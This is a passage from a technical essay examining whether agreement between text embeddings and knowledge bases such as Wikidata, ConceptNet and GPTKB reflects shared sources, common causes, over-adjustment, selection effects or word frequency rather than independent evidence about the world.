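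It is harder to tell how much of Wikidata's content comes from Wikipedia. Volunteers and bots have been filling Wikidata since 2012, and it was meant to support Wikipedia from the start. It supplies the links between Wikipedia articles in different languages and the data for many infoboxes. The two projects also share many editors. Facts can therefore move in either direction.

The best available measurement comes from *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021), which used a random 20% sample of Wikidata containing about 196 million statements. Of these, 77% had at least one reference. Two properties mark a reference as an import from Wikipedia or one of its sister projects. Each appeared on about 5% of references, so between 5% and 10% of references are marked this way, depending on how often the two properties occur together.

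The share of statements that came from Wikipedia could be well above or below this 5–10%, because Wikidata stores a reference once and attaches it to every statement it supports, and the number of statements per reference varies widely. Just over half of the references supported seven statements or fewer, while one reference to the Cebuano-language Wikipedia supported more than 700,000, or about 0.5% of all the referenced statements in the sample.

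The sources cited also vary by language and subject. In separate samples, Wikipedia accounted for 41% of Japanese-language references, 33% of Spanish ones and 28% of Portuguese ones. Among English references, 78% concerned biology and scientific publications, mostly through databases such as PubMed. An average dominated by genes and journal articles is therefore a poor guide to the sources for everyday concepts such as *dog* and *apple*.

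Wikidata may have no record of where its statements about the 20,000 common words in Christiansen and colleagues' comparison came from. Its guidelines don't require references for common knowledge, such as the fact that the sun is a star, an example Amaral and colleagues give. "Is a" statements like this one put concepts near each other in a graph. So the overall reference counts can't show how much of the structure relevant to the comparison came from Wikipedia.

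Wikidata also has large sources outside Wikipedia. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build knowledge bases, notes that many of Wikidata's entities have no Wikipedia article and came from libraries, museums, archives and governments. A typical import of this kind adds a book's author or a public school, along with its identifiers in the original catalogue. These imports make Wikidata as a whole less dependent on Wikipedia, but they add little about how everyday concepts are related.

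Measures of reference quality are a poor guide to whether content has an independent origin. *SQuIREL* (2026), a method for scoring how richly Wikidata describes an entity, leaves out references that record a Wikimedia import because they violate Wikidata's referencing policy. That is reasonable for judging quality, but an analyst looking for a shared origin needs those references most. If an editor replaces one with a citation to a book, the score goes up and the reference to the import is lost, though the statement itself is unchanged.

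### Knowledge bases inside the training text

The evidence that training text includes knowledge-base content is strongest for Wikipedia, which displays many of Wikidata's statements. *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons* (Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues, 2014) used a release of GloVe trained on 6 billion words from Wikipedia and a newswire collection, and another set of vectors trained only on the first billion words of English Wikipedia. DBpedia is also derived from Wikipedia, so comparing it with either set means comparing two resources that share a source.

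The evidence that embeddings were trained on text from dictionaries and word databases is indirect. The GloVe vectors that Speer and colleagues used came from 840 billion words of Common Crawl, a general crawl of the web. Wiktionary's entries are ordinary web pages, and ConceptNet's website displays its edges in plain English, so a crawl could easily have picked up both. Checking whether a particular crawl did so requires being able to search its text.

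Some comparisons can rule out part of this route. Google trained its best-known word2vec vectors on 100 billion words of news, which is unlikely to contain dictionary entries. It released them in 2013, three years before ConceptNet 5.5, so they can't reflect that version's web pages.

Even when a training text includes a dictionary, the effect on common words is probably small, because a few entries that mention *dog* add little to the millions of other sentences about dogs. The effect can be larger for rare words. If a word occurs 20 times in a corpus and five of those occurrences are in dictionaries, then dictionary writers supplied a quarter of the examples the model learns from.

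### Retrofitting and Numberbatch

Some vectors are deliberately built from both text and a knowledge base. The usual technique is retrofitting, which Faruqui and colleagues introduced to improve text embeddings. It adjusts trained text vectors so that words directly linked in a knowledge base end up closer together.

Let $\hat q_i$ be the original vector of word $i$, $q_i$ its new vector and $E$ the set of edges. Retrofitting looks for the new vectors that minimise

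$$\Psi(Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\alpha_i \lVert q_i - \hat q_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j)\in E}\beta_{ij}\lVert q_i - q_j\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term penalizes moving a word away from its place in the text embedding, and the second penalizes leaving linked words far apart. The weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_{ij}$ set the balance between them. Faruqui and colleagues set $\alpha_i$ to 1 and $\beta_{ij}$ to one divided by the number of neighbours of the word being moved. With these weights, each step puts a word halfway between its original vector and the average of its neighbours' current vectors. The vectors settle after about ten rounds.

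Suppose *dog* and *cat* start one unit apart, and their only edge in the graph connects them to each other. Retrofitting moves *dog* to the midpoint between its own starting place and *cat*'s current place, does the same for *cat*, and repeats until they settle a third of a unit apart. Two words with no edges stay as far apart as they were. Part of the final closeness between *dog* and *cat* therefore comes from the graph, but the final vectors don't show which part.

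Retrofitting often works well. Retrofitting skip-gram vectors to a lexicon called PPDB raised their rank correlation with human ratings of 3,000 word pairs from 0.678 to 0.732. But PPDB was itself built from text, so a "semantic lexicon" can be a summary of another corpus. Its makers matched translated documents word by word and counted two English words as paraphrases if they lined up with the same foreign word, as *jailed* and *imprisoned* might.

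Speer and colleagues built ConceptNet Numberbatch with a variant of retrofitting. They retrofitted the word2vec and GloVe vectors to ConceptNet separately, then joined the two tables and compressed the result to 300 dimensions. Words in the graph that have no text vector get $\alpha_i = 0$, so their position depends entirely on their neighbours. After retrofitting, they subtracted the average vector, because the procedure tends to pull every word towards highly connected ones such as *person*.

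Numberbatch combines word2vec and GloVe vectors with ConceptNet, so comparing it with any of the three is partly circular. This is easy to overlook because many applications that reason with ConceptNet use the Numberbatch vectors, as Ilievski and colleagues point out. A researcher who mistook them for a pure graph embedding could report agreement with GloVe that came from the GloVe vectors already in Numberbatch. Some of the vectors for the merged CSKG graph carry a similar risk, because Ilievski and colleagues made them by writing a sentence about each node and its neighbours and running it through the language model BERT.

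Numberbatch provides some evidence that ConceptNet doesn't just duplicate what is in text. On four tests of how closely words are related, it matched human ratings better than word2vec, GloVe or vectors from ConceptNet alone. If the graph only repeated what the text embeddings already had, adding it should have helped little. The evidence is imperfect because Numberbatch also combines two text embeddings, which could account for some of the gain. Still, ConceptNet could hold a good deal of separate content even if most of its edges share an origin with the text embeddings.

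### ConceptNet-PPMI and the common recipe

Speer and colleagues also made vectors from ConceptNet alone, called ConceptNet-PPMI. These avoid mixing ConceptNet with text embeddings, but they still rely on a method that other researchers had developed for text.

Speer and colleagues treated a word's neighbours in the graph as its contexts, just as methods for text use the words that appear near it. They built a table with a row and a column for every term with at least three edges, and entered in each cell the total weight of the edges between the two terms. As is usual for text, they then computed PMI with the correction for rare contexts, set negative values to zero, and compressed the table to 300 dimensions. Finally, they restored the terms they had left out, giving each one the average of its neighbours' vectors.

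If the text vectors come from the same procedure, that procedure could produce some of the agreement. PMI tends to overrate rare partners in both tables, and compression discards weak patterns from both. These effects probably can't put *dog* near *cat* in two unrelated datasets, but they could raise a score that already has some basis. Repeating the comparison with a different graph embedding, such as TransE, is an easy check, and it is worth doing because Chandrahas and colleagues found that the algorithm alone changes the shape of the space.

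Like a static embedding, a ConceptNet node also usually covers all of a word's meanings, so *lead* the metal and *lead* the verb share one node. Speer and colleagues chose this partly because ambiguous words are easy to extract from text, and they note that text embeddings treat words the same way. Both sources may therefore put *lead* near the same odd mix of neighbours, which counts as agreement even though neither has separated the two concepts.

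### Knowledge bases written by language models

People wrote every knowledge base described so far, or the sources it was built from. In the newest knowledge bases, a language model writes most of the content.

An early example of a knowledge base written by a language model is ATOMIC10X, from *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021). It extends ATOMIC, a collection of human-written knowledge about everyday events, such as what a person needs before going jogging (running shoes) or how someone feels afterwards. West and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with samples from a set of 100 human-written events to produce 165,000 events. GPT-3 then wrote ten continuations for each event and each of seven relations, again prompted with human examples. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples, compared with 608,936 human-written ones for the same relations.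 The estimated cost was about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for the human version.

People wrote the examples and made the judgements used to train a second model to filter out bad triples. But GPT-3 generated nearly all the content, based on what it had learned from text. If another language model's vectors match ATOMIC10X, the reason may just be that models trained on similar text produce similar associations.

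GPTKB needs no human examples of facts. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* describes how a program prompts a model for triples about one starting entity, picks out the new entities in the answers, and repeats the process with those.

According to that 2025 paper, the first run started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush and stopped ten steps away from him. GPT-4o-mini produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours, at a cost of $3,500. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 on a run of similar size with the stronger GPT-4.1.

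These versions identified entities mainly by name, so they confused Munich the city with *Munich* the film. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) fixed this by having the model decide whether each new name refers to an entity already in the knowledge base. The resulting knowledge base has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. The program uses embedding similarity to find the existing entities that the model should consider, which is a further link between the knowledge base and text embeddings.

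Human checkers judged 94.5% of 200 triples sampled from GPTKB 2.0 to be true. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were not in Wikidata, so the model that generated GPTKB did not just reproduce Wikidata's list of entities. Neither figure shows that the knowledge base is independent of text, because the checkers used evidence from the web and a model can learn about an entity from any page that mentions it. Comparing GPTKB with the vectors of the model that generated it would mean comparing two outputs of one system. This could show whether the model's statements fit its geometry, but it couldn't provide outside support for either.

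Knowledge bases generated from language models are likely to multiply. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a website where users choose a model, a topic and a starting entity, then download the finished database. Older sources have some protection from model-written text. In March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit their own writing or translate from other Wikipedias.

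Language models also help connect knowledge bases that people wrote. To link WordNet to Wikidata, Ilievski and colleagues collected 50 candidate Wikidata entries for each WordNet concept and kept the one whose description had the most similar vector in the language model XLNet. Students then checked about 112,000 proposed links and accepted 57,145. They could reject links but not add missing ones, so a study that relies on these links compares only concepts whose descriptions already had similar vectors in a language model.

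### The resources by route

The table rates each resource against an embedding trained on general web text that includes Wikipedia. The last column is a rough judgement based on the sources described above, not a measurement.

| Resource | Extraction | Inclusion | Mixing | Common recipe | Model authorship | Dependence on text that models read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Slight: thesauri, Brown Corpus | Possible | No | No | No | Low |
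| ConceptNet 5.5 | Most edges, from Wiktionary | Likely for Wiktionary | No | No | No | Medium; lower for volunteers' facts |
| Wikidata | Part; share of statements unknown | Yes, through Wikipedia | No | No | No | Medium; varies by subject |
| DBpedia | Nearly all | Yes, through Wikipedia | No | No | No | High |
| YAGO | Much of it, through Wikipedia or Wikidata | Yes, through Wikipedia | No | No | No | Medium to high; varies by version |
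| ConceptNet-PPMI | As for ConceptNet | As for ConceptNet | No | Yes, with PMI-based text vectors | No | Medium |
| Numberbatch | As for ConceptNet | As for ConceptNet | Yes | No | No | Very high |
| ATOMIC10X | Indirect, through GPT-3 | Possible for later models | No | No | Nearly all | High |
| GPTKB | Indirect, through the model | Possible for later models | No | No | All | Very high |

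## Common causes, mediators and selection effects

Two things can agree because they share a source, even if neither influences the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic account of this in *The Direction of Time* (1956). His account shows what an analyst has to control for when an embedding matches a knowledge base, and why a control that is right for one explanation (a common cause, a mediator or a selection effect) can be wrong for another.

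### Reichenbach's common cause principle

Take two kinds of event, $A$ and $B$, that happen together more often than chance would predict, so that $p(A \cap B) > p(A)\,p(B)$. According to Reichenbach's principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, either $A$ causes $B$, or $B$ causes $A$, or an earlier event $C$ causes both. In the last case $C$ must meet four conditions, where $\overline{C}$ means that $C$ doesn't happen:

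$$p(A \cap B \mid C) = p(A \mid C)\,p(B \mid C)$$
$$p(A \cap B \mid \overline{C}) = p(A \mid \overline{C})\,p(B \mid \overline{C})$$
$$p(A \mid C) > p(A \mid \overline{C})$$
$$p(B \mid C) > p(B \mid \overline{C})$$

The first two conditions require $A$ and $B$ to be independent once we know whether $C$ happened. In Reichenbach's terms, $C$ *screens off* $A$ from $B$. The other two require $C$ to make each event more likely. Any $C$ that meets all four conditions produces a correlation between $A$ and $B$.

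Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted on one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

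For embeddings and knowledge bases, a pair of words corresponds to a night. $A$ is the pair being close in the embedding, and $B$ is the pair being close in the knowledge base. $C$ must be true of some pairs and false of others. "These two words often appear together in Wikipedia" can therefore be the common cause, but "both sources used Wikipedia" can't, since it is true of every pair.

The principle has two complications. Events can have several common causes, so holding one fixed still leaves the correlation due to the others. A sample can also show a correlation when there is no common cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so bread tends to be expensive in years when the sea is high. The encyclopedia's explanation is that successive years are not independent observations. Pairs of words aren't independent either. In a list of 50 words, each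 word belongs to 49 of the 1,225 pairs, so if one word happens to be far from all the others in both sources, that single coincidence makes 49 pairs agree. A shuffling test should therefore shuffle the words rather than the individual distances.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

In *Philosophical Investigations* (section 265), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who isn't sure they remember a train's departure time and checks by picturing the timetable page. The picture is also a memory, so it can't confirm the first one. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure it is true.

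Suppose the newspaper gets nine in ten yes-or-no stories right, and a reader starts out thinking a story is as likely to be true as false. After reading one copy, the reader should put the odds that it is true at 9 to 1. A second copy shouldn't change the odds, because it would match the first whether or not the story was true. If a different newspaper, equally reliable and with its own reporters, reported the same thing, the odds would rise to 81 to 1.

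If a newspaper story is true, the event it describes is a common cause of every report of it. Two copies of the same paper also share a later cause, the edition they were printed from. Once we know what is in the edition, knowing about the event doesn't help us predict what is in either copy. The value of a second report therefore depends on the latest cause it shares with the first. An embedding and a knowledge base always have some history in common, so we need to find the latest cause they share.

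### The causal diagram

The influences on an embedding and a knowledge base form a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

- The world shapes what people know.
- What people know shapes the text they write and the knowledge bases they curate.
- Text shapes embeddings, largely through co-occurrence.
- Text also feeds knowledge bases, as when DBpedia's software reads Wikipedia.
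- Knowledge bases re-enter text through web pages that display their contents.
- Language models, which learned from text, write some of the newest knowledge bases.

Text and knowledge bases are sources for each other, and dating each version removes the apparent loop this creates in the diagram. The copy of Wikidata used to train the BigGraph vectors dates from March 2019, so it could have influenced the training text of later models, but those models couldn't have influenced it.

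DBpedia and an embedding trained on Wikipedia both derive from Wikipedia, so comparing them is much like comparing two copies of the same newspaper. WordNet and such an embedding mostly share an earlier source, what English speakers know and how they use words. Comparing them is more like comparing two newspapers whose reporters had the same education. GPTKB and the vectors of the model that generated it both come from that model.

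### A worked example with one shared statistic

The size of a correlation due to a common cause is easy to calculate if the relationships are linear. For each pair of words, let $s$ be a text statistic such as PMI, $e$ the similarity of the two words in the embedding, and $k$ their closeness in the knowledge base. Rescale all three to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that

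$$e = 0.7\,s + u, \qquad k = 0.6\,s + v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are unrelated to $s$ and to each other. The statistic then correlates 0.7 with embedding similarity and 0.6 with closeness in the knowledge base, and nothing else links them. The correlation between $e$ and $k$ is the average of their product. The terms with $u$ or $v$ average to zero, which leaves 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

An analyst who knew nothing about $s$ would see a respectable correlation of 0.42. But among pairs with the same value of $s$, only $u$ and $v$ vary, and these are unrelated, so the correlation is zero. Since few pairs have exactly the same value, analysts usually get the same result from the partial correlation, which subtracts the part of $e$ and $k$ that $s$ predicts and correlates what remains:

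$$r_{ek \cdot s} = \frac{r_{ek} - r_{es}\,r_{ks}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{es}^2)(1 - r_{ks}^2)}} = \frac{0.42 - 0.7 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.64}} = 0$$

The zero requires an accurate measurement of $s$; with a noisy one, part of the 0.42 survives.

It also requires $s$ to be the only common cause. Suppose a second text statistic, unrelated to the first, correlates 0.4 with embedding similarity and 0.3 with closeness in the knowledge base. This adds 0.12 to the correlation, for a total of 0.54. Holding $s$ fixed now leaves a partial correlation of 0.21. That remainder comes from the second statistic, so crediting it to a deeper kind of learning would be a mistake.

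Conversely, a partial correlation of zero does not prove that text contaminated the knowledge base. Take the earlier family tree of animals based on DNA. How closely two animals are related affects both their closeness in the tree, with a correlation of 0.8, and how often people write about them together, with a correlation of 0.75. Co-occurrence then correlates 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 with closeness in the tree. If co-occurrence also correlates 0.7 with embedding similarity, the embedding and the tree correlate 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and that correlation is zero once co-occurrence is held fixed. These are the same numbers as before, although no text went into the tree.

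The encyclopedia makes the general point with three variables. If $X$ and $Z$ are correlated and $Y$ screens them off, then $Y$ may be a common cause of both, or an intermediate step from $X$ to $Z$ or from $Z$ to $X$. The correlations are the same in each case, so an analyst needs other information, such as dates, provenance or an experiment, to tell the cases apart.

### Co-occurrence as a mediator and as a rival explanation

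A confounder is a common cause that distorts the estimate of the effect being studied, and a mediator is a variable through which one thing influences another. The same variable can be either, depending on which effect is being estimated. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of diarrhoea among children in Kenya, points out that if $A$ confounds the effect of $Z$ on an outcome, then $Z$ mediates the effect of $A$ on the same outcome. An analyst who wants both effects has to run two separate regressions.

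The role of co-occurrence depends on the reading. Under reading (a), that the relations are readable from the embedding, co-occurrence is a mediator. People who know that dogs bark write *dog* near *bark*, and the model learns from that text. Controlling for co-occurrence would remove the main way the relations could have entered the embedding.

Under reading (b), the embedding holds relations beyond those that frequency and pair counts supply. Co-occurrence is a serious rival explanation for the match, so a test of (b) has to control for it. Words that are close in WordNet tend to co-occur more, and Nava and Wyart prove that this alone can give word2vec vectors a hierarchical layout. A partial correlation of zero would count against (b), because it would leave nothing in the match for other kinds of learning to explain.

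Measuring the agreement with and without co-occurrence can't settle reading (c), that the agreement is separate evidence. A knowledge base extracted from the training text wouldn't be separate evidence, but it could give the same two results as the DNA tree, 0.42 and zero.

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal diagram to study why a model completes a sentence like "Barack Obama was born in …" as it does. In the diagram, facts influence how often a subject and an object co-occur, facts and co-occurrence influence the sentences people write, and the model is trained on those sentences. The paper holds co-occurrence fixed as a confounder when estimating the effect of having seen one exact sentence, but treats it as the cause when testing whether models simply pick the object that most often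 accompanies the subject.

The diagram in Elazar and colleagues' paper uses one node for both a knowledge-base triple and whether the fact is true in the world. That works for their question, which is about the model, but it can't represent a shared origin, which depends on how the fact got from the world into the knowledge base. They took their facts from a knowledge base built on Wikipedia, which was also in the training data of the models they studied.

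### Over-adjustment

Controlling for the wrong variable can increase bias instead of reducing it. Epidemiologists call this over-adjustment, as defined in *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually over-adjust by holding a mediator fixed when estimating a total effect. If the whole effect runs through that mediator, the estimate is zero however large the true effect is.

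In the DNA example, how closely two animals are related correlates at about 0.53 (0.75 × 0.7) with their similarity in the embedding, so the embedding is informative about biology. An analyst who controls for co-occurrence gets a correlation of zero and might wrongly report that the embedding contains no biological information. The zero means only that the embedding contains no biological information beyond what co-occurrence supplied.

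Smit and colleagues show that over-adjustment, which many researchers expect to make an effect look smaller, can also make it look larger. They simulated data in which education lowers the rate of smoking, smoking raises the risk of breast cancer, and education raises the risk in other ways. Overall, the risk was 2 percentage points higher among more educated women. With smoking held fixed, the difference grew to 13 points, because the adjustment had removed the one path by which education protected them.

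Something similar could happen with synonyms. Writers usually choose either *sofa* or *couch*, so the two may rarely appear together. But WordNet treats them as one concept, and word2vec puts them close together because they appear near the same words. For pairs like this, direct co-occurrence tends to reduce agreement, so holding it fixed could raise the score. Analysts should therefore state which statistic they held fixed, because "co-occurrence" might mean either how often two words appear together or how similar their neighbouring words are. Word2vec learns something much closer to the second.

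Over-adjustment can also be indirect. Smit and colleagues note that controlling for an effect of a mediator partly controls for the mediator. GloVe vectors are an effect of co-occurrence, so removing everything that GloVe predicts partly removes co-occurrence too. This is a reasonable way to test (b) but not (a).

### How the choice of words changes the score

Comparisons usually include only the words that both sources contain. This selection is hard to avoid, but it can change the correlation. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, illustrate the problem with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but if the bell rings and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads. Among the tosses that ring the bell, the correlation between the coins is −0.5. The bell is a *collider*, a variable that two others both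 influence. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider can create, hide or distort a correlation.

Selecting pairs of words can distort the apparent relationship between an embedding and a knowledge base. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 pairs are close in the embedding, 10% are close in the knowledge base, and the two are unrelated. Then 10 pairs are close in both, 90 only in the embedding, 90 only in the knowledge base, and 810 in neither. An analyst who drops the 810 as uninteresting keeps 190 pairs. Of the 100 that are close in the embedding, only 10% are close in the knowledge base, compared with all of the other 90. Pairs that are close in one source now seem less likely to be close in the other, and the same filter could hide a real match.

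The way an analyst links words to knowledge base items can also create a match. Wikidata has separate items for Mercury the planet, the metal and the god. An analyst who links the word *mercury* to the item whose description is most similar to the word's text vector has chosen that item partly because it agrees with text.

Most studies select words instead of pairs, as Christiansen and colleagues did, which is less obviously harmful. Nava and Wyart kept words that matched a noun in WordNet, were in the vocabulary of the language model Gemma, and had only one sense among the candidates. They then removed the other nodes and joined the paths across the gaps, so the choice of words changed the distances in the knowledge base as well as the list of items. For example, if *odd-toed ungulate* is missing from a model's vocabulary, *horse* moves a step closer to *mammal*.

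A study of pictures and words shows most clearly how much such choices matter. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of rotation and retrieval test between image models and language models, with 79,059 candidate words. With the image model ResNet152 and the language model OPT-30B, precision in the top 100 was 57.2% for words with one meaning and 25.4% for words with four or more. It was 64.0% for words outside the 100,000 most frequent and 24.7% for those in the top 10,000.

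Words with one meaning also matched Wikidata best, so keeping only those words should raise agreement with a knowledge base. If frequency has the same effect there, keeping only common words should lower agreement. The two effects may overlap, since common words tend to have more meanings. The figure for the most common words is the least certain, because it is based on fewer than 100 test pairs per run.

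For Wikidata, the effect of the word list depends on the graph embedding. When Christiansen and colleagues repeated their test with place names instead of common words, precision in the top 50 fell from 65.1% to 46.5% with ada-002 and the TransE vectors, but rose from 27.6% to 37.3% with BigGraph. The direction of a selection effect in one study is therefore a poor guide to its direction in another, and repeating the comparison with several word lists is a practical remedy.

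### The reply that the common cause is the world

Some researchers accept that there is a common cause but see no problem with it, because they take that cause to be the world. Li and colleagues state this most clearly, arguing that language models and image models train on independent data, so "the only common source of bias is the world", and any similarity must arise because both model it. Christiansen and colleagues say much the same in their discussion. The broadest version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates with a diagram showing images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality.

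The reply is strong. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but it helps forecast one because both follow from a drop in air pressure. Similarly, an embedding can be informative about animals because animals influenced what people wrote. A common cause alone is therefore no reason to reject a match.

Agreement between text embeddings and knowledge bases is separate evidence about the world only if the world is their *latest* common cause. If they also share a later cause, such as a text or a habit of writing, they could agree on something false. Two copies of a newspaper also have the world as a common cause, but their agreement adds no evidence about it because both reproduce the same text.

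Li and colleagues' evidence comes fairly close to meeting this condition. Their best match put the right word among the nearest 100 for 64% of concepts, whereas matching on word length and frequency did so for 0.6%. Some of their image models had learned from labelled pictures, and they suspect that the labels helped ResNet score highest. They therefore put most weight on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures and uses no labels. The largest MAE model still reached about 55%. But MAE was trained on ImageNet, whose pictures follow WordNet's categories, and the researchers got each concept's vector by averaging the pictures filed under its name. Human decisions about which things belong together therefore still affected how the pictures were chosen and sorted, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole match.

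The reply is much weaker when Wikidata or DBpedia replaces the pictures. Text and knowledge bases both draw on people's descriptions of the world, often the same ones. The reply also doesn't help with reading (b), because co-occurrence could reflect the world very accurately, and then pair counts would be enough to explain the match.

It is also unclear what the geometry represents. *Dog* and *cat* may be close because the animals are alike or because people write about them in similar ways, and either would raise a similarity score. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't solve it. It offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data. The process that generates text includes its writers. The scores may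 also overstate the convergence. Gröger and colleagues found that most of the similarity in overall geometry disappeared after they corrected for model size, while agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

### Telling world structure from habits of writing

Cases where the world and the writing differ are the best for separating their influence. People rarely write down what everyone knows, a tendency linguists call reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, note that "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe". "Green banana" is also more common than "yellow banana", because writers have less reason to mention the usual colour.

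If an embedding and a knowledge base both place *banana* closer to *green* than to *yellow*, the match reflects a habit of writing rather than the world. If both place it closer to *yellow*, the match follows the world even though phrase counts would suggest green. This one example is weak evidence, since other sentences do state that bananas are yellow. A few hundred such cases would be informative, particularly if the knowledge base's entries came from observation or measurement. Facts from ConceptNet's volunteers are also useful, because the project asked people for the obvious things that text tends to leave out.

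More text doesn't necessarily remove reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web collection of about two billion captioned pictures, describe where things are in relation to each other. In the image-and-text models they tested, neither more data nor larger models made up for such gaps. Christiansen and colleagues found a match that grows with model size, but this could be because larger models learn writers' habits more thoroughly.

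Researchers can also vary the writing while keeping the world it describes the same. Kamath and colleagues compared captions that people wrote for the same photographs under different instructions. Two sets of instructions produced two to three times as many captions with counting or spatial relations as the original instructions. Training a separate embedding on each set of captions would show how much of the geometry depends on the writers' habits, since the photographs are the same.

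## Word frequency as a shared cause

Writers use some words far more often than others. *Dog*, for example, is much more common in English text than *hound*, although the two mean nearly the same thing. Unlike co-occurrence, frequency is a property of a single word rather than a pair, but it can still be a shared cause of agreement between an embedding and a knowledge base if it affects the distances in both.

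### Five words and a perfect match

Suppose a text embedding places each word along a line by the logarithm of its frequency, and a graph embedding places it along a line by the logarithm of its *degree*, the number of edges it has in the knowledge base. Suppose also that a word's degree is the square root of its count in text. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Count in text | Position in text embedding | Edges | Position in graph embedding |
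|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1,000,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| dog | 100,000 | 5 | 316 | 2.5 |
| automobile | 10,000 | 4 | 100 | 2.0 |
| hound | 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 1.5 |
| oboe | 100 | 2 | 10 | 1.0 |

Every distance in the graph embedding is half the corresponding distance in the text embedding, so the RSA correlation and CKA are both 1. But the match contains no information about meaning. Both embeddings put *dog* twice as far from *hound* as from *car*, and *car* twice as far from *automobile* as from *dog*.

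A shuffling test wouldn't reveal the problem. Only two of the 120 possible orders of the words (the true order and its reverse) give a correlation of 1, so the match would pass as significant.

Word frequency explains only part of how real vectors are arranged. The agreement it can produce between text embeddings and knowledge bases depends on how strongly it affects each of them.

### Frequency in text embeddings

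The clearest evidence that word frequency affects static embeddings comes from scrambled text. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained skip-gram, GloVe and FastText on English Wikipedia and on a copy with its words in random order. The scrambled copy keeps every word's frequency but has no meaningful contexts, so if frequency didn't matter, all pairs of words should be equally similar on average. Instead, frequent words came out similar to one another. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings they tested.

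With ordinary text, the pattern varied by method. GloVe vectors were fairly similar for words in the same frequency range and dissimilar for words in very different ranges, much as in the five-word example. With skip-gram and FastText, only frequent words were similar to each other.

In BERT, word frequency had the opposite effect. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared BERT's vectors for the same word in pairs of sentences, some using the word in the same sense and others in different senses. More frequent words had lower cosine similarity, even among pairs with the same meaning. In the tenth of the examples with the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% were classified that way using a cut-off on cosine similarity. The vectors of a frequent word also vary more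 from sentence to sentence, which may be why cosine understates their similarity.

Comparing embeddings with a knowledge base requires similarities between different words, and frequency had a weaker effect on these in BERT. It explained 6% of the variation in cosine similarity between different words. Adding frequency to cosine as a predictor raised the explained variation in human similarity ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

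Frequency still affects newer models. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) studied the fixed table of vectors with which a language model begins processing text. The study used 153 versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B, saved from the beginning of training to the end. It used RSA to compare each version with human similarity ratings and with a table of differences in frequency rank, where the most common word and the third most common differ by two, as in the five-word example but at full scale.

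In Pythia, the match with the SimLex-999 ratings had nearly levelled off after 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps, while the match with frequency rank kept rising throughout. If a knowledge base also reflects word frequency, its agreement with a model could therefore keep growing after the model's match with human ratings has stopped improving.

Papadimitriou and Prince caution that they can't separate frequency from related properties such as grammatical function, since the most common words are words like *the* and *of*. Most knowledge-base comparisons leave such words out, so the effect may be smaller there. Among the thousand most frequent words, only the top hundred lost all trace of their random initial positions, so distances between rarer words are partly noise.

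Word frequency does not explain a good deal of the geometry. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, estimated the local dimension of two well-known sets of word2vec and GloVe vectors. Local dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a word's nearest neighbours spread out. The estimates were 26 to 27, compared with 61 to 71 for random points with about the same overall spread. Quigley then trained skip-gram and GloVe on part of Wikipedia and on scrambled copies of it. The models trained on scrambled text showed at most 13% of this gap, so most of the gap depends on which words occur together.

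A second measure is how much the neighbourhoods of adjacent words overlap. Skip-gram trained on scrambled text reproduced 91% of the extra overlap found with ordinary text, but this doesn't show that word frequency caused the original overlap. The model trained on scrambled text reached its score through hubs, words that are near neighbours of a great many others, while the model trained on ordinary text had few of them.

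These results make it unlikely that frequency explains much of the retrieval success with Wikidata, because retrieval depends on fine distinctions between near neighbours. The comparison of image and language models supports this, since matching on word length and frequency alone almost never found the right word. RSA over all pairs is more vulnerable to frequency effects, because most pairs are not near neighbours.

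### Senses, edges and relation types

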